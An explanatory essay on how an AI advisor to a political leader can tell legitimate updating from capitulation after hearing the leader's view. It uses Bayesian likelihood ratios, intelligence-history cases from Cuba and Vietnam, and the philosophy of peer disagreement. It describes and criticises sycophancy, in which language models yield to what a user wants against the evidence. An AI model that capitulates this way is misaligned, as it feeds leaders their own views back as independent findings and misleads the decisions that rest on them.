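# When an AI advisor should change its advice after learning the leader's view

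## What is the difference between updating and capitulating?

An AI advisor is a computer system that gives a decision-maker estimates and recommendations. Today it is usually a large language model like those behind ChatGPT. Suppose a president asks an AI advisor how likely a ceasefire is to last 90 days, and it estimates a 30% chance. The president replies that the ceasefire will last. When he asks again, its estimate rises to 63%.

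An advisor that raises its estimate from about 30% to 63% after hearing the president's view may have learned something or may have given way, and it could offer plausible reasons in either case. If the president spent the previous evening on the phone with the opposing commander, who agreed to pull his artillery back, the president's confidence may be the only sign of that call to reach the advisor. A large revision could then be right. But if the president negotiated the ceasefire himself, has staked his reputation on it and would call it durable whatever the reports from the front, his remark is almost no evidence that it will last, and the estimate should have stayed near 30%.

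Waiting 90 days to see whether the ceasefire holds also won't show whether the advisor updated or capitulated. The ceasefire may hold by luck after the advisor caved in, or collapse even though the advisor weighed good evidence well. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) judge a model's revision by the support available when it answers, because a trustworthy source is sometimes mistaken and a baseless claim sometimes turns out to be right.

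In this example, the president is the *leader*, the person the advisor serves. The 30% is the advisor's *independent estimate*, given before it learned his view, and the 63% is its *revised estimate*. Recording the first estimate before the leader speaks is a separate procedure called commit-then-reveal. The telephone call is *private information*, meaning relevant evidence that the leader has and the advisor lacks. *Legitimate updating* is a revision no larger than the information in the leader's view supports. *Capitulation* is a revision, or part of one, that the information does not support. A single revision can include both. If the president's remark justified a rise to 46%, the first 16 points were legitimate and the other 17 were capitulation.

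*Sycophancy* is a more familiar and broader term than capitulation. Shapira and colleagues use it for a model's habit of going along too readily with what the user seems to want or believe, even when good judgment points the other way. It is a disposition that shows over many conversations, and people who use the word often also mean that the model is seeking the user's approval. Capitulation describes a single revision, whatever its cause. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025), a framework for distinguishing sycophancy from rational revision, comes close to this usage. It treats a user's opinion as evidence and counts as sycophancy only the shift that remains after allowing for that evidence. It also uses "belief" to mean only the probability a model states when asked, with no claim about what happens inside the model. An advisor's "estimate" is best read the same way.

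### Evidence and expectation

The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard drew the standard distinction between two ways another person's view can influence someone in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). Informational influence is "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". Normative influence is an influence to conform to another person's expectations. They wrote that the two commonly occur together, but either can occur without the other. People sometimes say things they disbelieve because others believe them, or accept an opponent's belief as evidence without wanting to agree with him.

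Deutsch and Gerard's experiment tried to separate the two. New York University students had to say which of three lines matched a given line, an easy task, after hearing or seeing the answers of three other participants. Those answers were faked, and on 24 of the 36 judgments they were unanimous and plainly wrong. Students who sat face to face with the experimenters' confederates gave the same wrong answer 7.08 times on average. Students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button did so 5.92 times. Deutsch and Gerard told other students behind partitions that they formed a team, and that the most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. These students made an average of 12.47 errors.

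The lines and the false answers were the same with the prize as without it, so information can hardly explain why errors doubled. The teammates were strangers, so the students had no new reason to trust each other's eyesight. Seven of the 15 students in teams mentioned, unprompted, a feeling of obligation to the others, and none of the 13 without a team did. The average of 5.92 errors that students made behind the partitions without the prize is harder to interpret. In earlier work by Solomon Asch, people who judged such lines alone averaged well under one error, and Deutsch and Gerard took the students' far higher count as a sign that they were treating the others' answers as evidence. But many of the students had not understood that their answers were anonymous, so normative pressure probably still caused some of these errors.

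Deutsch and Gerard remarked that a measuring or computing machine could exert informational influence on a person much as another person could, but could hardly exert normative influence. With an AI advisor, the person is influencing the machine. The distinction applies even if the machine has no fear of ridicule, because training that rewards answers people like can leave a model inclined to say whatever its user seems to want. Language models often yield to their users.

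Informational and normative influence correspond poorly to legitimate updating and capitulation. An advisor can take the president's remark purely as evidence and still overrate it, as one might overrate a confident witness. The excess is capitulation in the sense defined above, even though the advisor wasn't trying to please anyone. Atwell and colleagues also point out that a model which habitually moves too little on new evidence may end up nearer the correct figure when a pull toward the user is added, which they call being right for the wrong reason. Whether a revision is legitimate therefore depends on its size relative to what the information justifies. The kind of influence matters for what the advisor will do next time, since an advisor that moved because the president expected it to will move just as far when the president knows nothing.

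### Facts and goals

A leader who says "the ceasefire will last" is making a claim about the world, which an advisor can weigh as evidence. Leaders also tell their advisors what they want. Suppose the president says he will keep monitors in the buffer zone as long as the ceasefire has at least a one in four chance of holding. He is deciding how much risk to accept for the sake of peace, and within the law that decision is his to make. The advisor may point out the deaths or expense the threshold could lead to, but its own estimate of the ceasefire's chances gives it no grounds to replace the threshold. If it estimates a 30% chance and therefore recommends keeping the monitors, it has not capitulated.

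An advisor can mistakenly let a leader's goals influence its estimates. For example, it may notice that the president badly wants the ceasefire to last and let its estimate drift above 30%, although it has learned nothing new about the two armies. But a leader's goals can be relevant evidence when he can affect the outcome. If the president is resolved to send another thousand monitors, the ceasefire is more likely to hold. The advisor should then raise its estimate by as much as the extra monitors improve the ceasefire's chances, and no further just because the president wants it to last.

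Leaders already bring both kinds of question to chatbots. *AI in government?* (Thanh Danh, 2025) reports that Ulf Kristersson, then prime minister of Sweden, told the business newspaper *Dagens Industri* in August 2025 that he often used such tools for a "second opinion". He asked, for example, what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. A second opinion is useful because it does not start from the first, so a chatbot that already knows which way the prime minister leans may no longer be able to give one. His spokesman answered worries about leaks by saying that no security-sensitive information goes into these tools, according to Euronews' *لم نصوت لتشات جي بي تي* (2025). That precaution is sensible, but it means that a leader whose confidence rests on an intelligence report can tell the chatbot about that confidence without being able to share the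 report.

A dispute in South Korea in October 2026 concerned the line between facts and goals. President Lee Jae Myung had the head of a new investigative agency attend a Cabinet meeting, and critics objected that the agency might one day have to investigate the government. Lee replied on X with a post headed "I asked Gemini", in which he shared an answer in his favour from Google's chatbot. Opposition politicians asked Gemini their own questions and published answers that went against him, and one accused him of getting "a biased answer through a biased question" (The Korea Times, *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*, 2026). His office responded that he had only checked facts about the law and had not asked an AI how to govern.

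The posted answer goes beyond facts. UDN's *李在明稱「我問過Gemini」作施政答辯* (2026) reproduces the full text, which quotes the constitution and the Government Organization Act on the president's power to supervise agencies, then dismisses the critics' position as sophistry and a dangerous idea. What the statute provides is a fact anyone can check, but whether attendance would damage the agency's independence in practice is a forecast. How much independence should count against presidential supervision is a question of goals, which a chatbot can't settle by looking something up.

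None of this shows that Gemini gave way to President Lee. His opponents asked different questions, and chatbots can answer even identical questions differently, as the researchers Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler observe in an analysis cited in The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026). Testing whether it gave way would require asking Gemini the same question many times, with and without Lee's opinion.

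It is hard to say how common such consultations are. Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026 that he uses AI but declined to say how. In European Pravda's *Премьер Эстонии рассказал, что использует ИИ в своей работе* (2026), Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, described mostly clerical uses: summaries of articles, alerts and simple presentations. Such requests give a chatbot few chances to side with him. According to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026), Britain's technology secretary and AI minister had not used chatbots for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025, although the previous technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT for policy advice.

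### The arithmetic of a revision

Whether 63% was too high is a question with a numerical answer, once one more number is known. A *probability* runs from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), so the advisor's independent estimate is 0.30. *Odds* express the same thing as a ratio, the chance that the claim is true over the chance that it is false:

0.30 / 0.70 = 3/7, or "3 to 7".

The missing number is the *likelihood ratio*: how much more probable the leader's statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. Imagine many ceasefires that look to the advisor just like this one. Suppose that presidents predict success in 80% of the cases where the ceasefire goes on to last, and in 20% of the cases where it goes on to collapse. Then the likelihood ratio is

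0.80 / 0.20 = 4.

*Bayes' rule*, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, has a simple form in odds. The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio:

3/7 × 4 = 12/7, which as a probability is 12 / (12 + 7) = 0.63.

Atwell and colleagues write the rule in probabilities, which gives the same result: (0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) ≈ 0.63. The advantage of the odds form is that it separates the advisor's own evidence, represented by the 3/7, from the leader's contribution, represented by the 4, so anyone who wants to defend the 63% has to justify using 4.

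| Likelihood ratio of the president's remark | Estimate it supports | What the move from 30% to 63% was |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (he would say it either way) | 30% | all capitulation |
| 2 | 46% | 16 points of updating, 17 of capitulation |
| 4 | 63% | all legitimate updating |
| 8 | 77% | legitimate, and too small |

One can also work backwards from a revision to the likelihood ratio that would justify it. Atwell and colleagues mention a model that goes from 0.70 to 0.95 after hearing a user's opinion, with no other evidence in between, and call this sycophantic. But the jump alone cannot show sycophancy if, as they accept, an opinion is evidence. It takes the odds from 7/3 to 19, which would be justified if the user were about eight times as likely to voice that opinion when it is true as when it is false. Few users are that reliable on an uncertain question, but an official who has just read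 the signed agreement might be.

A last tool measures how good an estimate turned out to be. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for "it happened" and 0 for "it did not". Lower is better. If the ceasefire lasts, the revised estimate scores

(0.63 − 1)² = 0.14,

against 0.49 for the independent estimate. If it collapses, the scores are 0.40 and 0.09, and the independent estimate wins. One ceasefire therefore says little about the advisor. Over many cases the score becomes informative, because it is a *proper scoring rule*: a forecaster gets the best average by reporting its true estimate.

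In the second row of the table, the president's remark supports 46%. If ceasefires of this sort do last 46% of the time, an advisor that says 46% averages 0.248, one that ignores the president and stays at 30% averages 0.274, and one that goes to 63% averages 0.277. The last advisor overrated a remark that did contain information, and so scores slightly worse than if it had never heard the remark.

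## What can a leader's view tell an advisor that it does not already know?

The move from 30% to 63% rested on a likelihood ratio of 4. That figure came from an invented president who says "it will last" in 80% of the ceasefires that do last and in 20% of those that collapse. Now imagine a more cheerful president, who says it in 90% of the ceasefires that last and in 80% of those that collapse. He recognises more of the successes, yet his remark has a likelihood ratio of only 0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125, or 9/8. The advisor's new odds are

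3/7 × 9/8 = 27/56, which as a probability is 27 / (27 + 56) ≈ 0.33.

The same words from the cheerful president justify a rise of about 3 points instead of 33. The same calculation works for "it will collapse", with a ratio of 0.20 / 0.80 for the first president and 0.10 / 0.20 for the cheerful one.

| Starting from 30% | After "it will last" | After "it will collapse" |
|---|---|---|
| First president (80% and 20%) | 63% | 10% |
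| Cheerful president (90% and 80%) | 33% | 18% |

The cheerful president predicts success so often that the advisor learns little from hearing it. He rarely expects a collapse, so when he does, the advisor should lower its estimated chance of success by 12 points.

The ratio also depends on what the advisor has already read, so a leader who is usually right may still add nothing. Suppose a president repeats the conclusion of his morning briefing, which is right 80% of the time both when ceasefires last and when they collapse. His remark has a ratio of 4 for someone who hasn't seen the briefing, but a ratio of 1 for an advisor that has read it, because given that briefing he would say the same thing whether the ceasefire was going to last or collapse.

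### What a leader may know

Sherman Kent ran the CIA office that drafted the American government's intelligence forecasts. *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964) sorts the statements in a forecast into three kinds: established facts, things that somebody knows but the forecaster does not, and things that nobody knows, such as a decision no one has made yet. A leader can sometimes help with the last two.

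A leader's view may reflect secret intelligence that the advisor has not seen, such as an intercepted order telling the opposing army to stand down. But secret reports can be wrong. The CIA's *Prelude to Crisis*, a collection of declassified documents from 1962, includes an internal review that counted 211 intelligence reports of missile activity in Cuba from before that year. Every one was false or a misreading of something else. A leader who had seen a few of them would have had private information that was wrong. Leaders may also trust a report more because it was stolen. Kent wondered whether the Kremlin had discounted its own ambassador's reading of the American mood because it did not come from a clandestine operation, though he admitted he was guessing.

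Private talks with other leaders have a similar weakness. If the opposing commander promises by telephone to pull back his artillery, the promise is evidence of his intentions only if a commander planning an attack would have been less likely to make it, and such a commander might well make it. On 11 September 1962, Moscow publicly denied that it intended to establish a base in Cuba. According to the CIA timetable, work on the medium-range missile sites at San Cristóbal began within about ten days. A call may still give the president details that the advisor can't get from a communiqué, such as whether the commander had dates and road names ready, or what he asked for in return.

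Experience is harder to assess because the leader may be unable to explain the judgments that come from it. A president who has negotiated for thirty years might sense that a commander is stalling without knowing what in the commander's behavior suggested it. His hunch can still be evidence, but its strength depends on whether he has made many such judgments and found out afterwards which were right. Few heads of government see enough ceasefires for that. If the advisor has a record of the president's earlier hunches, it can estimate their likelihood ratio directly. Without that record, it has little reason to set the ratio far above 1.

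The leader's own intentions are different, because he can help to make his prediction come true. Suppose the advisor gives the ceasefire a 45% chance if the president sends another thousand monitors and a 25% chance if he doesn't, and thinks there is a one in four chance that he will send them. Its overall estimate is

0.25 × 45% + 0.75 × 25% = 30%.

If the president then says he has decided to send them, and is certain to follow through, the estimate should rise to 45%, whether or not he is a good forecaster. If leaders carry out such decisions only 80% of the time, it should rise only to 0.80 × 45% + 0.20 × 25% = 41%. Some discount of this kind is nearly always right. Kent suggested asking people about next year's holiday, writing down the answer, and asking again a year later.

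The advisor's estimate can affect the outcome when the president's decision depends on it. If he will send monitors only when the chances look good, a low estimate can cause the collapse it predicts. A single figure doesn't show this, so the advisor would do better to give him two estimates, 45% with the monitors and 25% without.

### What can make it worthless

An advisor may count the same evidence more than once if several people rely on a shared source. Suppose the president, his defence minister and his chief of staff all say the ceasefire will last, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. If they reached their views separately, the combined ratio would be 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which would raise the advisor's estimate from 30% to 96%. If all three are repeating one briefing, the combined ratio is only 4, or 1 if the advisor has read the briefing too. Forecasting theory has a formula for sources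 that overlap only in part.

Sometimes the shared source is the advisor itself. Suppose an aide asks a chatbot about the ceasefire on Monday, gets an encouraging answer and puts it in a memo. On Thursday the president, who has read the memo, tells the chatbot that prospects are good. The chatbot may not recognize its own answer, because it may have no record of Monday's conversation and the aide may have paraphrased the answer. If it then raised its estimate, it would be treating its own earlier answer as new evidence. Asking the president where he got his view would help, if he remembers.

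Wishful thinking makes a leader's remark less informative to the extent that it leads the leader to say the same thing whether the situation is good or bad, as with the cheerful president in the table. Wanting peace does not by itself make his view uninformative, since many people who badly want something can still tell when they won't get it.

A public bargaining position is worse evidence. A president in the middle of negotiations can hardly announce that he expects the ceasefire to fail, because saying so might end it. He will say it is holding whether or not he believes it, so the ratio is close to 1 even if his private judgment is excellent. An advisor should therefore give less weight to a view the leader states in a speech than to the same view stated in a closed meeting. His own troop movements may be better evidence of what he expects than the speech is.

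### Reasons and bare assertions

When the president says only that the ceasefire will last, the advisor has to judge the claim by how often he says this and how often he is right. If he adds that the opposing commander withdrew his guns on Tuesday, the advisor can check whether its own evidence already includes that fact. If not, it can look for satellite images of the empty gun positions, and if it finds them, the president's reliability hardly matters.

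The advisor should then count the artillery pullback as evidence only once. Suppose commanders pull back their artillery in 60% of ceasefires that last and in 15% of those that collapse, a ratio of 4. If the pullback is the president's only reason for confidence, the advisor should raise its estimate from 30% to 63%. If it multiplies the odds by 4 for the pullback and by another 4 for his confidence, it will wrongly arrive at 87%.

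This is the main reason to ask, "What do you know that I don't?" The answer may justify a larger or smaller revision than the bare assertion did. Until the president gives a reason, his confidence may be based on a phone call or an intercept, and the advisor is right to give his view some weight for that possibility. If he replies that everyone at dinner was optimistic, the advisor should remove that weight. Asking can also reveal that he was stating a goal ("it has to last") rather than making a forecast.

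A leader's reason for a view is not necessarily evidence for it. People can usually produce a reason when pressed, and a well-phrased argument with no new facts may give the advisor nothing it hadn't considered. Experiments can test whether language models distinguish such arguments from evidence.

Often the leader cannot share the evidence for his view because it is secret, but he can still describe it without revealing it. He can say whether it came from someone with direct access to the commander, whether it is newer than the advisor's latest report, and whether it concerns orders or only morale. These details don't identify the source, but they help the advisor tell an intercepted order from a rumour.

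The advisor can also report 30% on the evidence it has, and add that private evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise this to 46%, and a ratio of 4 to 63%. The president, or an official with clearance to read the report, can then decide which ratio the evidence deserves. The president may choose the ratio he likes best, but he can see that he chose it, and the advisor hasn't presented his confidence back to him as its own finding. Over time, someone can also check how often "I can't tell you why" turned out to be justified, which matters because a leader can say it on any occasion.

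### Cuba, September 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union was shipping large quantities of arms to Cuba, including anti-aircraft missiles. John McCone, the director of the CIA, suspected that nuclear missiles would follow. McCone is only an approximate example of a leader with advisors, since he was the analysts' superior and their most important reader was the president. But his case is unusually well documented, because he spent most of September on his honeymoon in France and had to argue with his analysts by cable.

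McCone raised the possibility of medium-range missiles on 10 August and repeated it to President Kennedy that month, according to his own summary in the CIA collection. He wrote the summary after the missiles had been found, but his September cables also survive. On 10 September he cabled that he found it hard to explain such costly air defences unless they were there to hide something that would come later. The Board of National Estimates, the senior panel responsible for the forecast, replied that other explanations were more reasonable and that Moscow would think the risk of an American intervention too great. In its estimate of 19 September, SNIE 85-3-62, the board wrote that putting missiles in Cuba would be incompatible with Soviet practice to date. McCone objected the next day that the Soviets might take an unexpected risk to gain a bargaining position elsewhere. On 14 October an American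 spy plane photographed the missiles.

McCone, the analysts' director, had no secret source. He called his view a "hunch", and he had drawn it from the same shipments they were studying. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the analysts reached the wrong conclusion "despite the objections" he had made, but their error alone does not show that they should have listened to him. McCone and the Board also disagreed about what it meant that refugees and legal travellers were still leaving Cuba and talking. McCone thought this made it odd to spend so much on secrecy, unless whatever was to be hidden had yet to arrive. The Board thought a sudden halt to this traffic would be a strong sign of a secret build-up, and it had seen no halt.

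The analysts did weigh McCone's argument, but they can be faulted for how little their estimate moved. Suppose they had privately put the chance of missiles at 10% and thought his argument tripled the odds. (Both numbers are invented; the estimate contains none.) The chance would then have risen to 25%. "Unlikely" would still have been the right word, but a 25% chance of nuclear missiles is a much stronger case for sending spy planes. On 7 September, McCone had asked for repeated flights. Three days later Secretary of State Dean Rusk, worried about losing a plane, pressed for shorter and safer routes, and by 4 October no flight had covered the western end of Cuba for a month.

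Kent admitted that "we came down on the wrong side" but defended the reasoning. He wrote that no report available by 19 September pointed clearly to missiles. Investigators later picked out eight reports from more than a thousand, but in his view two or three of them at most should have made anyone pause. He doubted that a softer estimate in early October would have led the government to act. His best-known explanation is that the analysts could not believe Khrushchev would make such a mistake. This candid explanation also suggests that they were too sure of what a sensible Soviet leader would do.

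A 2005 paper from the CIA's analysis school was harsher. It listed seven errors behind the agency's intelligence failures, including groupthink and the failure to offer alternative scenarios. Smith, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, returned to Kent's article and concluded that the drafters had not made all seven. That seems fair about alternatives, since the estimate discussed the missiles and noted what Moscow would gain from them, although it gave that possibility too little weight.

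### Vietnam, 1963 and 1967

Five months after the Cuba estimate, McCone rejected another of the Board's forecasts, and this time the Board gave way. Ford, who describes the episode in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, an official history, wrote the first drafts of the estimate himself and so has a stake in defending them. The draft of February 1963 was pessimistic about South Vietnam's war against the communist insurgents. McCone complained that it contradicted "the people who know Vietnam best" and told the Board to consult them. The people consulted were mostly generals and senior officials in charge of the war effort, and they all found the draft too bleak.

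They had experience and access that the analysts lacked, which was a reason to give their views weight. But much of their information came through a chain of command that filtered out bad news. General Earle Wheeler, the Army's chief of staff, objected to a passage about South Vietnamese soldiers abusing villagers, saying that neither he nor the commander in Saigon had received such reports. A member of the drafting staff pointed out that American officers back from the field confirmed the abuse in private but seldom put it in official correspondence. Wheeler would have received no reports whether or not the abuse was happening, so the Board could infer almost nothing from their absence.

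The final version, in April, said that the situation was improving. Three weeks later riots broke out in the city of Hue, and by the end of the year McCone had apologised to Kent. In the meantime McCone had told President Kennedy that the estimate "indicated we could win", so the officials' optimism came back to the president as the judgment of his intelligence analysts. Ford thinks McCone distrusted the Board's pessimism partly because it had been so wrong about Cuba. If so, he drew too general a lesson from one success, because he could spell out the argument for his doubts about Cuba but was relying on other people's confidence about Vietnam.

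In 1967 the military command and the CIA disagreed about how many enemy fighters there were in South Vietnam. The command's published figure was about 299,000. CIA analysts thought that was far too low, and including the part-time village militias would have raised it to between 420,000 and 431,000. In August General Creighton Abrams, the deputy commander, asked for the militias to be left out. He wrote that the command had been "projecting an image of success" and that reporters would draw a gloomy and mistaken conclusion from the higher number. On 10 September George Carver, the CIA director's special assistant for Vietnam, cabled from the negotiations over the count that the military seemed to be under orders not to go above 300,000.

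If Carver was right, the military's total was no evidence of whether the true number was above 300,000, because the command would have reported a lower number either way. Carver inferred the order from how the officers behaved, and Abrams's message makes that inference plausible. Even so, the CIA agreed that November to an estimate, SNIE 14.3-67, that left the militias out of its total. The CIA was yielding to another part of the government, without the president asking it to, but an advisor makes the same mistake when it accepts a figure that it knows the leader would have given whether or not it was true.

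The military did have a substantive argument for leaving the militias out of the count of fighting troops. Its officers said the militias were poorly armed villagers, and field commanders might have known better than analysts in Washington how dangerous such people were. The analysts had reason to weigh that argument as evidence, but not the military's worry about the press. The military raised both together, and people still disagree about which one decided the matter. Ford calls the result a "calculated understating" of the enemy's strength. General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam, denied any deception and sued CBS for libel over a 1982 documentary that accused him of it. He dropped the case in 1985 before the jury could decide.

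How much harm the lower count did is also uncertain. At the end of January 1968 the communists attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive, and its scale shocked a public that had been hearing about progress. Ford blames the undercount in part, but also a misreading of the enemy's intentions. The CIA's Saigon station had warned that a general offensive was coming, but CIA headquarters did not share its view.

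## What does the philosophy of disagreement say an advisor should do?

John McCone and his analysts disagreed about Cuba even though they had studied the same evidence. Philosophers have argued since the 1990s about what people should do when they discover such a disagreement. They have mostly discussed *epistemic peers*, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. A president and his AI advisor are hardly ever peers, but this simple case shows how much a disagreement should matter when neither person has private information.

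### Splitting the difference

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes five friends who agree to split a restaurant bill evenly after adding a 20% tip. Two of them work out the shares in their heads. One becomes confident that each person owes $43, and the other $45. They have done this many times and usually agree, and when they don't, each is right about as often as the other. Neither is more tired or has drunk more wine. Christensen thinks that each should now consider $43 and $45 about equally likely, however sure they felt before. Philosophers call this position *conciliationism*.

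The friend who said $43 should become less confident in her answer even if she added correctly. Christensen compares her to a doctor who works out a dose and then learns that she has taken a drug that makes 99% of people get such calculations wrong. The doctor should have someone check the dose even if she is in the unaffected 1%, because she can't tell that she is.

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) defends a closely related position, the *equal weight view*. In Elga's example, two friends who consider themselves equally good judges watch a horse race, and one thinks horse A won while the other thinks horse B did. Suppose it were reasonable for the first friend to be 70% confident that she is right, simply because the judgment is her own. After 100 such disagreements, she could conclude that she had been right about 70 times and her friend about 30, and that she was therefore the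 better judge, without learning the result of any race. Elga calls this absurd and infers that she should have been 50% confident each time.

Under Elga's equal weight view, your probability should equal the one you would have given beforehand, supposing that the two of you would reach these conclusions in these circumstances. Despite the view's name, this is not always the average of your two estimates. An advisor with good records could apply the rule almost literally. If it estimated about 30% on 100 earlier occasions when the president predicted success, and 46 of those occasions ended in success, it should now say 46%.

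The best-known objection is that anyone who followed this rule would have few opinions left, since clever and well-informed people disagree about nearly everything in politics. Elga replies that we seldom count our opponents as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, but they have also argued about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of it. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, those other disagreements lead her to expect Beth to be wrong about it, so she need not give Beth's view as much weight as her own.

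This lets Ann keep her convictions, but Elga admits that she ends up listening most to people who already agree with her on related questions. An advisor that treated the president this way could dismiss his view of the ceasefire because it had disagreed with him about the last six ceasefires, even though, unlike Ann, it can check how those turned out.

Another objection applies the equal weight view to itself. Weatherson points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that able philosophers reject the view, so its defenders seem bound to doubt it. Christensen conceded much of this in an interview with 3:16 AM. He said he was significantly less confident in conciliationism than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists accepted it, but suspected he was still a bit more confident than it allowed. That inconsistency is awkward for a philosopher, but it hardly shows that the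 two diners may ignore each other.

Wilson (2010), in *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity*, found a more practical fault in Elga's rule. An advisor that applies the rule and then learns something new can end up with a different estimate from one that learns it first. Plain averaging shows how this can happen. Suppose the advisor says 30% and the president 70%, and both then learn of an artillery pullback that multiplies the odds by 4. If they average first, they reach 50% and then 80%. If they account for the pullback first, they reach 63% and 90%, which average to about 77%. The order should not matter, and some formulas forecasters use to combine probabilities avoid the problem.

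### Keeping the original evidence

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2010) objects that the equal weight view, on which peers who disagree should split the difference, makes the original evidence irrelevant as soon as both have formed opinions about it. Suppose two peers study the same reports. One gives a claim a 20% chance, which is what the reports support, and the other misreads them and gives it 80%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, whatever the reports contain.

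In another of Kelly's cases, the reports support 30%, but both people misread them, and one estimates 70% and the other 90%. They compare estimates and settle on 80%. On the equal weight view, 80% is now the reasonable estimate, although neither person had a good reason for a high one. A defender could say that splitting the difference is necessary for a reasonable estimate but not sufficient. Kelly answers that one person in the first case would then be reasonable and the other not, even though they have the same evidence and the same estimate of 50%.

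His alternative, the *total evidence view*, is that what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and the fact that you and the other person judged it as you did. In the first case, that puts the right estimate somewhere between 20% and 50%. Peers' opinions count for more as more peers give them independently, and with enough peers they can outweigh almost any evidence. In Kelly's example, a mathematician finds a correct proof, but every colleague she shows it to calls it unsound. She should become somewhat less confident in it, even though it is correct.

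But a mathematician with a bad proof may feel just as sure. If you can't tell whether your own proof is good, you can't easily follow a rule that gives extra weight to the correct reading of the evidence. Kelly replies that someone who recognises what the evidence supports is better justified in her opinion than someone who misjudges it, even if both feel equally certain.

He may be right about who is justified, but the total evidence view is less useful as advice. An advisor that misread the reports will also believe that it recognised what they support, so it will keep its estimate. The view is more useful to someone who reviews the advisor's work later and can reread the reports to check what they supported at the time.

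### Holding one's ground

*Steadfast* views allow you to keep your opinion, at least sometimes, after you learn that a peer disagrees. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen disagrees about politics with people who are as able and well informed as he is. He is inclined to think he must have some insight that he can't communicate to them. Christensen objects that van Inwagen's only evidence for this insight is the disagreement itself, which his opponents could cite just as well. If your watch shows 4:10 and a friend's equally reliable watch shows 4:20, the fact that yours is on your wrist is no reason to trust it more.

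A more promising argument is that the same evidence can support several reasonable estimates. Kelly describes two people with the same evidence, one 70% confident and the other slightly less, who each recognise that the other's estimate is reasonable. Neither seems required to change their estimate. Conciliationists usually answer that any body of evidence supports exactly one level of confidence, which is a very strong claim.

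Christensen tests the argument on two doctors with the same patient. One is 65% confident of the first diagnosis and the other is 65% confident of the second, because they give different weight to simplicity and to fit with the data. The treatment for the first diagnosis is excruciatingly painful. The doctor who favours that diagnosis can hardly order the treatment while admitting that her colleague's opposing estimate is just as well supported. An advisor faces similar pressure if its estimate will decide whether monitors stay in the buffer zone. If the reports support any estimate from 25% to 35%, the advisor can reasonably stay at 30% when the president says 33%. But if the president says 70%, at least one of them has read the reports badly.

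The last argument for the steadfast view is Kelly's 2005 claim that only the person who misjudged the evidence has to revise their view. Christensen tests this claim with an ordinary diner who gets $43 when 17 expert calculators all get $45. It would be grossly irrational for the diner to remain as confident as before, even if he turned out to be right. By 2010 Kelly agreed that a peer's disagreement usually requires some revision, as the mathematician's case shows.

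### Judging the leader before hearing him

Christensen's arguments depend on the *independence principle*, which says that when you judge how likely the other person is to be wrong, you should leave out the reasoning that led you to your own answer on the disputed question. If you get $43 and she gets $45, you can't conclude that she made a mistake because the answer is $43, but you can take into account that she has had four glasses of wine. *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism* (Christensen 2011) defends the principle against critics and argues that less conciliatory views face some of the same difficulties.

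One way to apply it is to ask the question in advance. Christensen imagines two weather forecasters with equally good records who are about to study the same data. Before they start, each considers who would more likely be wrong if one said 55% and the other 45%. Both should answer that they are equally likely to be wrong. If they then reach those figures, each will have an argument for her own, but each knew beforehand that she would.

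This gives an advisor a reason to decide how much it would trust the president's judgment before it hears his view. If it waits, it may underrate his judgment of generals because he disagrees with its 30% estimate, or overrate it because it knows what he hopes to hear. If it wrote down a likelihood ratio of 2 beforehand, his remark raises its estimate from 30% to 46%, and it would have to explain any further change.

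The advance judgment can depend on circumstances. In one of Elga's examples, your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and you are 80% confident in advance that she would be the one who was wrong if you disagreed on a hot day. If you then do disagree on a hot day, you should be 80% confident that she is wrong, whatever you think of her judgment in general. An advisor could likewise write down different ratios for closed meetings, speeches and the week before an election.

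The president will often give his view in the same message as his question, so the advisor can't judge his reliability before hearing it. Elga says that a "prior" judgment need not come earlier in time. If you know about Jennifer Lopez from the tabloids and also from meeting her, you can ask what you would think of her without the tabloids. People can only imagine setting information aside in this way, but with an AI advisor, someone could open a fresh session of the same model, show it the president's forecasting record and nothing about this ceasefire, and ask how far to trust him. The separation would be imperfect, since the model may have learned about him in training.

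### When the leader's view looks absurd

Suppose the second diner says $450 each, which is more than the whole bill. The first diner can surely dismiss this, but doing so seems to require her own reasoning about the bill, which the independence principle forbids her to use. Philosophers who think she can dismiss it give different reasons.

Christensen explains her trust in her answer by the kind of reasoning behind it. She has made a common-sense check, that a share can't exceed the total, and this kind of check goes wrong far less often than mental arithmetic. She also has good reason to think that her friend did not make it. In Elga's version, the answers are $28 and $280. He argues that before the meal she would have agreed that if she ever found her friend's answer insane, the friend would probably be the one in error. Kelly gives the simplest explanation, which is that her evidence against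 $450 is strong enough to overwhelm her friend's opinion. Bogardus (2009) defends equal weight but finds both Christensen's and Elga's explanations inadequate, and bases his own on the difference between knowing something from reports and knowing it directly.

Being very confident is not enough to justify dismissing someone who disagrees with you. In another of Christensen's cases, your friend holds one of a million lottery tickets, and the ticket's number is the sum of three figures printed on it. You add them up, see that the total doesn't match the winning number, and remain at least 99.9999% sure that she lost. Then she adds them up and announces that she has won. Unless she is joking, you should become much less sure, because she is as likely to have added correctly as you are.

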